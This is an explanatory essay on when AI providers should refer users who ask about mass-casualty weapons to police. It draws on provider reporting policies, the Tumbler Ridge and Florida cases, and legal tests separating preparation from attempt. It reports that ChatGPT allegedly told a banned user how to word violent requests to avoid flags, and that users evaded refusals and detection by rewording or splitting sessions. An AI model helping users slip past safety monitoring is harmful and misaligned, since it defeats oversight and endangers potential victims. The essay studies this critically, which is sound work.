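# When should AI providers report users who ask about mass-casualty weapons? Preparation, attempt and the reporting threshold

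## What decision does an AI provider face when a user asks about a mass-casualty weapon?

An AI provider is a company that offers an AI system to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. Some users ask about mass-casualty weapons, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosive devices able to kill many people at once. Students, historians, doctors and novelists have good reasons to ask, but occasionally the person asking may want to use such a weapon. The provider often learns of the question before the police do, and it then has to choose whether to answer, refuse, close the account or tell the authorities. A referral is a report that a provider makes to the police or another authority on its own initiative. A provider's reporting threshold is the facts and degree of belief it requires before making a referral.

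Criminal lawyers have long dealt with the similar question of how far a person must go towards a crime before the state may punish them. They usually distinguish preparation, meaning acts that make a later crime possible, from attempt, meaning acts done with intent to commit the crime that go far enough towards it to deserve punishment. Whether AI providers can use the same distinction depends on what they are deciding and how much they know when they decide it.

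### From a flagged message to a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) is the fullest public account of the procedure. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence, so the first response comes from the model, within seconds. Separately, automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, including classifiers that score conversations for signs of prohibited use. When one of these systems flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding messages and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for closer review. For a serious breach, OpenAI closes the account and any others it can link to the same person. The user can appeal.

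In the small number of cases that go further, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts when the case is difficult. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It applies this test with some flexibility, because a user may be dangerous without typing out a target, a method and a date.

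A provider can also tell people other than the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes much the same stages but adds that, where the evidence allows, investigators work out who is behind the account. A case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates the whole process. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The block worked, but the application placed the research at a military institute, which worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, in countries Anthropic does not serve, covert access to American models.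 Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

AI providers routinely ban accounts but refer few cases to law enforcement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for breaches of every kind, including being in an unsupported country. It gives no count of police referrals over violence or weapons alongside that figure. An OpenAI blog post cited by Constantin reports only that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Because the two figures come from different companies, they can't be used to calculate a referral rate.

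### Four thresholds

Public argument about these cases tends to run four decisions together. Different people make them, on different evidence.

| Decision | Who makes it | What has to be true | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model or a classifier, in seconds | The answer would help somebody build or use a weapon | A researcher goes without help, or an attacker gets it |
| Ban | The provider | The user broke the provider's rules | An innocent user loses an account, or a dangerous one keeps it |
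| Report | The provider | The case meets the provider's reporting threshold | Police question an innocent person, or nobody warns them about a dangerous one |
| Convict | A court | The prosecution has proved every element of a crime | An innocent person goes to prison, or a guilty one goes free |

A provider can refuse to answer without forming a view about the user. If an answer would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the provider can withhold it from everyone, including honest chemists.

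A provider can ban a user only for breaking a rule, and that rule may have little to do with danger. In two separate cases, Anthropic banned researchers who had used Claude for computational work on toxins, which they framed largely as a search for medicines. Anthropic said it banned them because they were in regions it does not serve. Its biology classifier was designed to keep novices away from known weapons, so it had allowed most of the work, and the researchers had met few refusals before losing their accounts. Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm.

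The most important decision here is whether to report a user as well as ban them. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons over the previous year. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which retells the Journal's report, says some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), but this is a machine-written entry in an incident database and therefore a weak source for that detail. If so, that may have been the correct decision for nearly all of these users, since a suspension is no evidence that the user meant to poison anyone.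 But OpenAI had also banned, without reporting, the account of the person who later carried out the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

A referral can also quickly lead to criminal charges. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. Her case did not involve a mass-casualty weapon, and the charge may not lead to a conviction.

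### What a conviction requires

For most serious crimes, a court convicts only if the prosecution proves both an act and a guilty mind. The act, or *actus reus*, is something the defendant did, or failed to do when the law required it. The guilty mind, or *mens rea*, usually means an intention to bring about the harm, though recklessness or negligence is enough for some crimes. A careful driver who kills a pedestrian by accident lacks the guilty mind, and a man who lies in bed planning how he would kill his neighbour has not committed the act.

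Legal systems punish some acts committed before the intended harm occurs, so that the police can intervene before a weapon kills hundreds of people. These inchoate offences are mainly attempt, conspiracy (agreeing with someone to commit a crime) and solicitation (asking or urging someone to commit one). Because the harm has not happened yet, the case depends heavily on the defendant's state of mind, and the prosecution normally has to show that the defendant intended the full crime. Jurors can infer that intention from the circumstances. Legal systems differ over how far a person must go before preparation becomes attempt.

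It is hard for a provider to judge a question by the user's act and intent. Typing a question is an act, but almost always a lawful one, and people who ask how something works seldom say why they want to know.

The decision also depends on how sure anyone has to be. Lawyers distinguish several levels of certainty, and the level required generally rises with the severity of what the state wants to do to the person. Bare suspicion is the lowest, a hunch that its holder could not justify to anyone else. Reasonable grounds to suspect require specific facts suggesting that something may be so, even if it probably isn't. At roughly this level, American police can briefly stop and question a person, and an English constable can make an arrest. Probable cause, which American police need for an arrest or a search warrant, requires stronger facts. American courts describe it as a fair probability and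 decline to give a percentage. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Any reporting threshold sets both how strongly the provider must believe something and what it must believe, but people who argue over thresholds often mention only one of these. In OpenAI's phrase, "credible" describes the strength of the belief and "imminent" describes its content. A provider that kept the same standard of belief but dropped imminence would report quite different people. For example, someone who needs two years to build a weapon poses no imminent risk, however certain the provider is of the plan.

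Referrals and convictions also serve different purposes. By the time a court judges what somebody did, the police have searched the house, read the bank statements and interviewed the neighbours. A provider that makes a referral is asking the police to start that investigation. It would be odd to require the provider to have evidence that only the investigation can produce. This is a fairly strong reason to think that the reporting threshold should be lower than the threshold for conviction.

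Referring a user to the police is a more serious step than banning them. A referral gives the state a private conversation and may bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller. A mistaken ban is easier to repair than a police visit, which can't be undone. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals from banned users in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of them, or about 11%, so those users could get their accounts back. Most banned users never appealed, so this is not the error rate for all bans.

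### What the AI can contribute, and what the provider can see

How much a question should worry a provider depends partly on what its system can supply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), compiled with guidance from more than 100 experts, noted that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. That does not mean the tests found such help, and companies have wavered over how to interpret them. According to The Decoder's account of the *Journal* story, OpenAI rated GPT-5 high-risk for biology in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn.

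More recent evidence suggests greater capability. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but in September 2026 it said it could no longer give that assurance for its current models. In the cases it found, the help its models gave varied widely. One researcher planning experiments on bird flu got mostly clerical help, because classifiers had restricted the work to Anthropic's weakest models. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on a family of dangerous viruses, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. Outside biology, a group in Yemen used Claude instead of software engineers to write guidance code for a rocket. The group test-fired the rocket, and the test appears to have failed.

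These people already had expertise, and many had laboratories or hardware. An AI system can give knowledge, plans and code to someone who has none of these, but that person must still get materials, equipment and practice elsewhere. The provider therefore cannot see much of the work it takes to turn an idea into a weapon.

The provider has the user's text and some account data, such as an email address and the network the user connects from. It does not know whether the user works on vaccines or has a garage full of equipment, or what the user's family has noticed. The text is often ambiguous because biology is dual use, meaning the same information can serve a weapon or a cure. Sometimes even the user does not know which of these their work serves. Most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

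Competent people also take care to say little. The group in Yemen split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow, buying goods with both civilian and military uses, asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane. Anthropic's investigators conclude that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. If they are right, a provider that waits for users to say they intend to kill will mostly report those least able to build a biological weapon. The inference is much weaker for a shooting or a crude bomb, because an unsophisticated person can still kill that way.

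### Six users

Six invented users make the difficulty easier to handle, and any proposed threshold has to give an answer for each of them.

- User A, a student, asks how a type of weapon works and why it is banned.
- User B keeps asking for production instructions, rewords the request after each refusal, and gives no purpose.
- User C does the same as User B and says that they have bought materials.
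- User D says that they want to kill many people at a named place, but shows no means of doing it.
- User E tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks online as well as converse, to order the materials.
- User F is two people who share an account and divide the work between them.

User A has given no sign of a guilty mind or of any step towards a crime, and the provider can answer while leaving out operational detail. User B is harder to judge. The persistence is some evidence of purpose, but a teenager testing the filter or a stubborn chemistry teacher might persist in the same way as a poisoner. User C has apparently acted outside the conversation, but the provider has only User C's word for it, and people boast and lie to chatbots.

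User D, by contrast, states an intention plainly but shows no sign of being able to carry it out. The Florida prosecution is the closest real case because it also began with violent statements a person made to a chatbot.

The provider's own system would place User E's order, so the provider has a record of the act, which is better evidence than talk, and may be able to stop it. But the order may look as ordinary as the Moscow manager's price enquiries, especially if User E spreads it over several suppliers and days.

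User F matters because an agreement between two people can itself be a crime, long before either of them is close to having a weapon. A provider may not notice that two people are involved. Anthropic's investigators found a larger example of this problem when they traced the grant application that Opus 5 had drafted to a relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

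## Where have AI companies drawn the line so far?

AI companies have mostly written their reporting rules after an attack, and nearly all the public cases involve guns. The case closest to a mass-casualty weapon is also one of the earliest. On 1 January 2025, an American soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fuel and fireworks outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the shot set off the load. He died, and the explosion injured seven bystanders. After the police identified him, an OpenAI investigator found that five days before the explosion he had asked ChatGPT how much of an explosive product he could legally buy, where to get supplies along his route, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information, according to the Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a reprint from the *New York Times*.

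Each of those questions could have an innocent explanation, but together they look much more like preparation. OpenAI gave the logs to the police after the explosion, when the logs could serve only as evidence. It then set up AutoInvestigator, an internal channel where an automated monitor alerts staff when a user seems to be heading towards violence.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 that monitor flagged a Canadian teenager who had been discussing gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting that some safety staff wanted to alert the police. The company banned the account but decided not to alert them.

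OpenAI has not published the conversations. The American magazine *Mother Jones* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI banned the account because she had sought advice on mass-killing scenarios set in a famous real shopping mall (the Canadian Press summary is in paNOW's *‘Horrifying’* (2026)). If so, the reviewers knew of a possible target, though not the one she later attacked.

OpenAI's general argument for restraint is that a police interrogation is distressing and many alarming chats turn out not to involve a real threat. But a report about a planned attack also shows the police what the chatbot contributed, and Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, told the *Times* that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that reflected badly on its product. This is one former employee's view of the company's motives, and it doesn't show why OpenAI stayed silent in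 June 2025. Still, any provider has an incentive not to report chats that make its product look bad.

Marple thinks the police should decide which threats are credible. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, expects the provider to investigate first, for example by finding out where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they seem to have the means to carry out the threat. But he also says that a company can't tell what is going on "behind the keyboard", and he regards acting on such content as an ethical obligation. He and Marple disagree more about how much a provider should find out before calling the police than about when to worry.

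After the ban, the teenager used a second account, which OpenAI's system for recognising returning banned users failed to detect. *Mother Jones* journalist Mark Follman says he reviewed "significant portions" of her chat history. According to his report, she told ChatGPT about the ban, and it explained what had caused the flag and advised her on wording violent requests so that they would "never get flagged again". ChatGPT sometimes refused her, but she got round the refusals by repeating a request or changing it slightly. Follman says the accounts also contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious.

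On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the authorities only after the attack. It found her second account after her name became public and reported it to them as well.

The reports of the chats call for some caution because *Mother Jones* did not disclose its sources and OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described another media report with similar allegations. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police were still investigating in late September and had not said what they found in the accounts.

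One of Follman's unanswered questions is whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. If they did, and reviewers let it pass, OpenAI had a second chance to call the police and didn't take it. If they didn't, even a very low reporting threshold would have made no difference to that account, because a threshold applies only to conversations that somebody reads.

The case also shows a problem with banning a user and taking no further action. She learned from the ban that OpenAI was watching, and by Follman's account ChatGPT then helped her avoid notice. The operator of the covert biology platform that Anthropic shut down also returned within days. A ban may still be right when there is too little evidence for a referral, but it can leave the provider knowing less about a dangerous person than before.

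Nobody can say whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received it more than seven months before the attack, and it might have concerned a mall. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the attack "could have been prevented". That is possible, but it depends on what officers would have found at her home and what the law would have let them do.

### What OpenAI changed

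Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa on 24 February 2026 and came away "disappointed". Two days later O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, sent a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. Planning had to be both credible and imminent, so a credible plan for the following year would not have met the threshold, and neither would a threat for the next day that nobody believed.

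According to O'Leary, OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack in the chat. Reviewers can therefore refer a user who leaves out any of these, but the revised test still requires "an imminent and credible risk".

The change from "planning" to "risk" may matter more than the added flexibility. A reviewer can look for a plan in the text of a conversation, but judging a risk requires predicting what a person will do, which may mean considering their state of mind, persistence and fascination with earlier killers. This lets the company report a larger number of dangerous people, but makes its decisions harder for outsiders to check.

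O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". That is hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", since the attack was more than seven months away. Reviewers may now treat a risk as imminent when the person seems volatile, whatever the likely date, or the company may be judging the account with hindsight. The public wording doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters a lot for mass-casualty weapons, which can take a long time to prepare.

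User D, one of the invented users from the previous section, names a place and says they want to kill many people there. The absence of any means or date was a good reason not to report them under the old test but no longer is under the revised one, so a reviewer who believes the threat could refer the case. User C, who keeps asking for production instructions and claims to have bought materials, is a less clear case. The claim makes the risk more credible, but User C may be months from having a weapon and may never get one. User B has given no purpose and taken no known step, and would probably get a ban at most.

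It is also unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary dated the change to "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* says its reporters asked for the exact date and got no answer. If the change came before 10 February, OpenAI already held the records of a banned user who met the new criteria. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts banned under the old criteria. Such a review would have been an obvious precaution, and would have taken fairly little work if it covered only bans for violence.

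O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on how sensitive the automated systems are. Eby called the commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold, arguing that companies can't be trusted to set their own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised. 512 Pixels, in *Sam Altman Apologizes to British Columbia Community*, presented the apology alongside the safety post that OpenAI published on 28 April. British Columbia and survivors of the shooting are suing the company. After the *Mother Jones* report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, notes that he may have meant a digital safety bill the government had already proposed.

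### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's April post describes its current procedure, which runs from automated flag to human review to investigation. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Constantin reports that OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings. These measures give the company options short of a ban. Ending chats may also leave reviewers with less to read, since a user can't go on to reveal a plan in a chat that has ended.

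In the same announcement, OpenAI reported making more than 200 referrals between July and September. According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company did not disclose the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of users or conversations behind the figure. OpenAI also did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. Without earlier totals or outcomes, outsiders cannot tell whether the revised criteria led to more referrals or how many of the people referred were dangerous.

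OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer. The farmer had allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt through his lawyer.

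He was detained 54 days before 13 August, or around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. The case may show the system working, but it can't be one of the 200. His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, it supports Marple's worry about companies holding back what their product said. It would also make the messages harder for police to interpret, because a remark can look quite different once you know what prompted it.

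OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation material in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. It gives no figure for violence referrals, probably in part because federal law requires the child-safety reports but leaves violence referrals to the company's discretion.

OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The company says the report will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or any error rate.

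### Anthropic's referrals

Two of Anthropic's referrals became public in the autumn of 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary based on press accounts, compares them.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic reported this to the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local paper that he had been joking. By 4 September he had not been arrested or charged.

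Early on Saturday 26 September, a woman in Florida wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next night she added that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, as described in Constantin (2026), *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, Anthropic's monitoring picked up the messages, and a human review team read them because of their severity and reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. Court records show that she was charged on 30 September with a felony under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The sheriff says she described using AI as a "diary". Her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, was set for 2 November.

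Her case is close to User D's, with one addition. She named a place and an intention, and then claimed to have a gun. Anthropic couldn't check whether the gun existed, but deputies could.

The San Francisco case is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats threats in general, because the man had threatened the company's own staff, and a company would readily report that. Even so, nearly four days passed between the message and the call. If he had intended to carry out the threat that weekend, the referral would have come too late.

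Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". This wording is much broader than OpenAI's test. It covers property as well as people and doesn't mention imminence, so it could apply to someone two years from having a weapon. But it only permits Anthropic to share data and doesn't specify when it will. Brinsa complains that the company's policies don't explain who makes the decision, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that don't meet the threshold. I think that complaint is fair and also applies to OpenAI, though less strongly because OpenAI has at least published a test.

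### Other providers

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property |
| Human review | Trained reviewers, then investigators, with outside experts in difficult cases | A review team reads the flagged messages |
| Recipient | Law enforcement, including the FBI for a user in Brazil | Local police in the two public cases |
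| Published numbers | More than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, without outcomes | Bans and appeals, with no count of violence referrals beside them |

Under its long-standing policy on government requests, Google may give information to a government agency when it reasonably believes that this can prevent a death or serious physical harm. The policy's wording is closer to Anthropic's than to OpenAI's and, like Anthropic's, doesn't commit the company to reporting anyone.

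Some developers cannot make referrals because they never see users' conversations. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, the numerical files that make a model work, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models privately. A strict reporting rule for hosted chatbots would therefore miss anyone who runs a model at home, and might encourage careful users to do so.

### Biological and chemical weapons

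These policies deal mainly with violence, and they fit a threatened shooting better than a slow attempt to make a poison or a pathogen. OpenAI's April post lists weapons development among the uses it may prohibit, next to threats and terrorism, but sets no separate test for reporting it. In June 2025, while preparing for models with stronger biology skills, OpenAI had said that it might notify law enforcement in egregious cases of misuse. "Egregious" doesn't require imminent danger, so it might cover User C, but it is vague enough to leave the decision almost entirely to the company.

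OpenAI may not have referred any of the hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. Among the cases described so far, the closest to a biological referral is Anthropic's disclosure to government authorities about the covert biology platform, but that case concerned an organisation evading restrictions on who may use the models.

The users in the San Francisco, Florida and Brazil cases had all allegedly said whom they wanted to hurt. A person working quietly towards a biological weapon has no reason to name a target to a chatbot, so a reviewer who waits for signs of imminent violence may never see any. OpenAI has not disclosed whether any of its roughly 200 referrals concerned a chemical or biological weapon.

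## When does preparing a crime become attempting it?

OpenAI refers users who pose an "imminent" risk. Deciding whether a risk is imminent is similar to deciding when preparation becomes an attempt, which judges have done for well over a century. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Attempt* (2025) reports that American federal courts have had little difficulty with the intent that an attempt requires, but much more with how far the person must have gone. Under federal law, an attempt almost always carries the same penalty as the completed crime, while someone who has only prepared may have committed no crime.

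### Why most preparation goes unpunished

One reason is doubt about what the person means to do. Many customers buy a chemical for ordinary purposes, and the purchase looks the same when one of them wants it for a bomb.

People preparing a crime may also change their minds. In 1899 Lincoln Peaslee, a Massachusetts carriage painter, arranged combustible materials in his workshop, hoping to burn it down for the insurance. He offered to pay an employee to start the fire, but the employee refused. The two men later drove towards the building, but Peaslee changed his mind a quarter of a mile away and turned back. Chief Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court wrote in *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901) that a person who still has something left to do may decide not to do it. If arranging the materials had already made Peaslee guilty, he would have had less reason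 to turn back.

The last reason is to limit the state's power. If a plan and a trip to a hardware shop were enough for a conviction, prosecutors would rely mainly on diaries, letters and private conversations. One federal appeals court, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, warned of "the danger of convicting for mere thoughts, desires, or motives".

Some lawyers find these reasons less persuasive. In *Conspiracy and Attempts*, a 2009 report on reforming English law, the Law Commission considered the point in relation to conspiracy. It thought that distance from harm was too vague an idea to limit criminal liability, and saw nothing wrong in principle with banning conduct meant to cause harm later. It did accept that the further someone's conduct is from harm, the stronger their claim to be excused because of their motives. Legislatures can also make an early act a crime in its own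 right. Canada did so with the online luring of children, and the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. Legare (C.B.)* that the offence covers conduct that comes before even an attempt.

### How much is left to do

The oldest tests measure the distance between what the defendant has done and the finished crime. Under the last-act test, there is no attempt until the defendant has done everything they need to do to commit the crime. In *People v. Murray* (1859), a man had eloped with his niece, whom he could not legally marry, and had sent for a magistrate to perform the ceremony. The California Supreme Court reversed his conviction for attempt because the couple had not yet stood before the magistrate, ready to take their vows. Under this rule, the police would have to wait until an attacker was about to release a mass-casualty weapon. Holmes thought the reasoning in *Murray* went too far,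 and US federal courts do not require a last act.

The physical-proximity test is a little looser. The defendant may still have more to do, but must have come close to the crime. *R v Robinson*, an English case of 1915, shows how demanding the test can be. A jeweller hid his stock, tied himself up and shouted for help, so that he could claim insurance for a robbery. The police found the jewellery before he had sent in a claim. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed his conviction for attempting to get money from the insurers, because he had not yet approached them.

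Holmes's test, dangerous proximity, also depends on how serious and likely the harm is. In *Peaslee* he wrote that preparation may amount to an attempt if it "comes very near to the accomplishment of the act", and that how near it must come depends partly on how much fear the crime arouses. The court thought a jury could have convicted Peaslee of a crime, but did not decide whether it was attempt or solicitation. It set the verdict aside because the indictment had not mentioned his offer to the employee. Holmes added that collecting materials would be too remote if the person had no present intention of using them. Someone who planned to start the fire themselves would have to intend to do it "without much delay", at a time and place where they could.

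New York's highest court applied a stricter test for attempt in *People v. Rizzo* (1927). Four men, two of them armed, drove around the city looking for a man they thought was carrying a payroll. The police arrested them before they found him, and the court decided that they had not come close enough to robbing anyone to be guilty of attempted robbery.

Holmes's approach has lasted. An opinion in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Van Bell* noted that the state's few cases on attempt still drew on *Peaslee* and one other Holmes decision. The Congressional Research Service finds the same thinking in federal cases, where judges accept an earlier act as an attempt when the crime would do more harm. A textbook chapter, *§ 27.06 Actus Reus of Criminal Attempts*, adds that courts accept an earlier act when the evidence of intent is stronger. Someone with a detailed plan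 for a mass poisoning could therefore be guilty of attempt at an earlier stage than a burglar. It is hard to say how much earlier, because no court has quantified these factors.

The indispensable-element test gives a clearer answer. Under it, a defendant has not attempted a crime while he still lacks something the crime requires. In *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), a man took an undercover agent's money, went to look for his heroin supplier, failed to find him and gave the money back. Never having had any heroin would have been a complete defence under this test, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for attempting to distribute it. The test works especially badly for biological weapons, because it would protect a person who had done years of careful work and lacked only the organism.

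### What the act shows about the person

Other tests depend more on how determined the defendant is. Under the probable-desistance test, the defendant must have gone so far that they would probably have committed the crime if nobody had intervened. Peaslee's case shows why such predictions are risky, since he drove away after preparing almost everything.

Under the abnormal-step test, preparation becomes an attempt when someone goes past the point where an ordinary citizen would have stopped. Peaslee probably passed that point when he laid out the materials. The test makes some sense for crimes that tempt ordinary people, such as tax fraud. But an ordinary citizen would never start on a mass poisoning, so every step towards one looks abnormal.

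Sir John Salmond, a New Zealand judge, set out the unequivocality test in *R v Barker* (1924). The act itself has to show the criminal purpose, apart from anything the defendant said about it. Someone who buys matches to burn a haystack has not attempted arson, because people buy matches for many other reasons, but lighting one beside the haystack may be enough. The test protects people whose conduct is ambiguous. It also means that a chat log can do little to turn an ambiguous purchase into an attempt, because the log consists almost entirely of what somebody said.

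The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, approved the Model Penal Code in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. For an attempt, Section 5.01 of the Code requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate other evidence of the person's criminal purpose. According to *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, a chapter on the Code, this test widens liability for attempt on the theory that someone who takes such a step is already dangerous. The corroboration requirement is meant to reduce the risk of convicting innocent people.

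The Code also lists acts that a judge may not dismiss as insufficient if they strongly corroborate the purpose:

- lying in wait for the intended victim, searching for them or following them
- enticing the victim to the place planned for the crime
- reconnoitring that place
- unlawfully entering a building, vehicle or enclosure where the person plans to commit the crime
- possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime, or that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances
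- possessing, collecting or making materials at or near the planned place, with no lawful purpose
- soliciting an innocent agent to carry out an element of the crime.

The men in *Rizzo* would have been more likely to be convicted of attempt under the Code, because they were searching for their victim. Other acts can qualify too, but nothing on the Code's list resembles asking how a weapon works.

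A Colorado bomb plot shows how much the choice of test can matter. In July 2001 the owner of a Denver gun shop refused to sell gunpowder to Charity Lehnert, who would not say why she wanted it, and reported her number plate to the police. Days later a friend of Lehnert's told the police that she was planning to kill two officers with pipe bombs. The police found almost all the necessary parts in her flat, along with directions to one officer's house. A jury convicted her of attempted murder, and she was sentenced to 30 years in prison. The state's court of appeals reversed the conviction, largely because she had not finished the bombs or placed them near her intended victims.

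The Colorado Supreme Court restored Lehnert's conviction. Coats (2007), in *People v. Lehnert*, explained that under the state's statute, the firmness of her purpose mattered more than how close she came to killing anyone. Lehnert had told her friend what she meant to do, so the jurors did not have to infer her intention from her acts. They needed the acts only to confirm that she was serious. She had found another shop when the first turned her away, altered some of the parts and driven past the officer's house several times. The gun-shop owner had reported her on far less evidence than the jurors had.

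Colorado's rule is slightly wider than the Code's because it treats any strongly corroborative act as a substantial step. Under the Code, an act must be strongly corroborative, but that may not be enough. Norman Abrams, a law professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued in 2019 that the Code's drafters had interpreted corroboration so loosely that it hardly limited liability.

Federal judges sometimes go back to asking how close the crime was. In a 2023 decision, one appeals court reviewed four substantial-step cases and found that every defendant had finished planning, had the means to commit the crime and intended to commit it imminently. In three of the four, the crime was no more than a day away. Lehnert would have had a better chance in that court because his bomb was unfinished and no date for an attack was known.

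### England, Canada and Germany

In England, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the crime. *R v Geddes* (1996) is the leading example of how narrowly judges can read those words. A teacher saw Gary Geddes in the boys' toilets of a school he had no connection with. He left behind a rucksack containing a large knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment (trying to detain someone unlawfully), but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. He had equipped himself and got into position, but he had not approached any pupil. LCCSA's *R v Gary William Geddes* (1996), a summary from an association of London criminal solicitors, attributes the result to insufficient evidence of an attempt. Under the Model Penal Code he might well have lost, because he had entered the school unlawfully and taken the equipment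 there.

Canadian judges have more discretion. Under section 24 of the Criminal Code, whether an act is too remote to be an attempt is a question of law, so the judge decides it, not the jury, as York University's *Proximity to the Attempted Crime* (2007) explains. The leading case is *R v Deutsch*. Melvin Deutsch told women who applied for a secretarial job that they might have to sleep with clients to win contracts, and that they could earn as much as $100,000 a year. The Supreme Court held that this could be an attempt to procure them for sex, even though he had not yet offered any of them the job. It dismissed his appeal in July 1986, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Melvin P. Deutsch v. Her Majesty the Queen*.

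The Revue de droit criminel (2025), a blog on Canadian criminal law, quotes Justice Le Dain as writing that nobody had found a satisfactory general test for separating preparation from attempt, or could find one, and that judges must use common sense. They compare what the defendant did with the full crime and consider how much time, distance and further action lay between the two. Le Dain added that an act can be an attempt even when a long delay separates it from the full crime, which could matter for a weapon that takes months to make.

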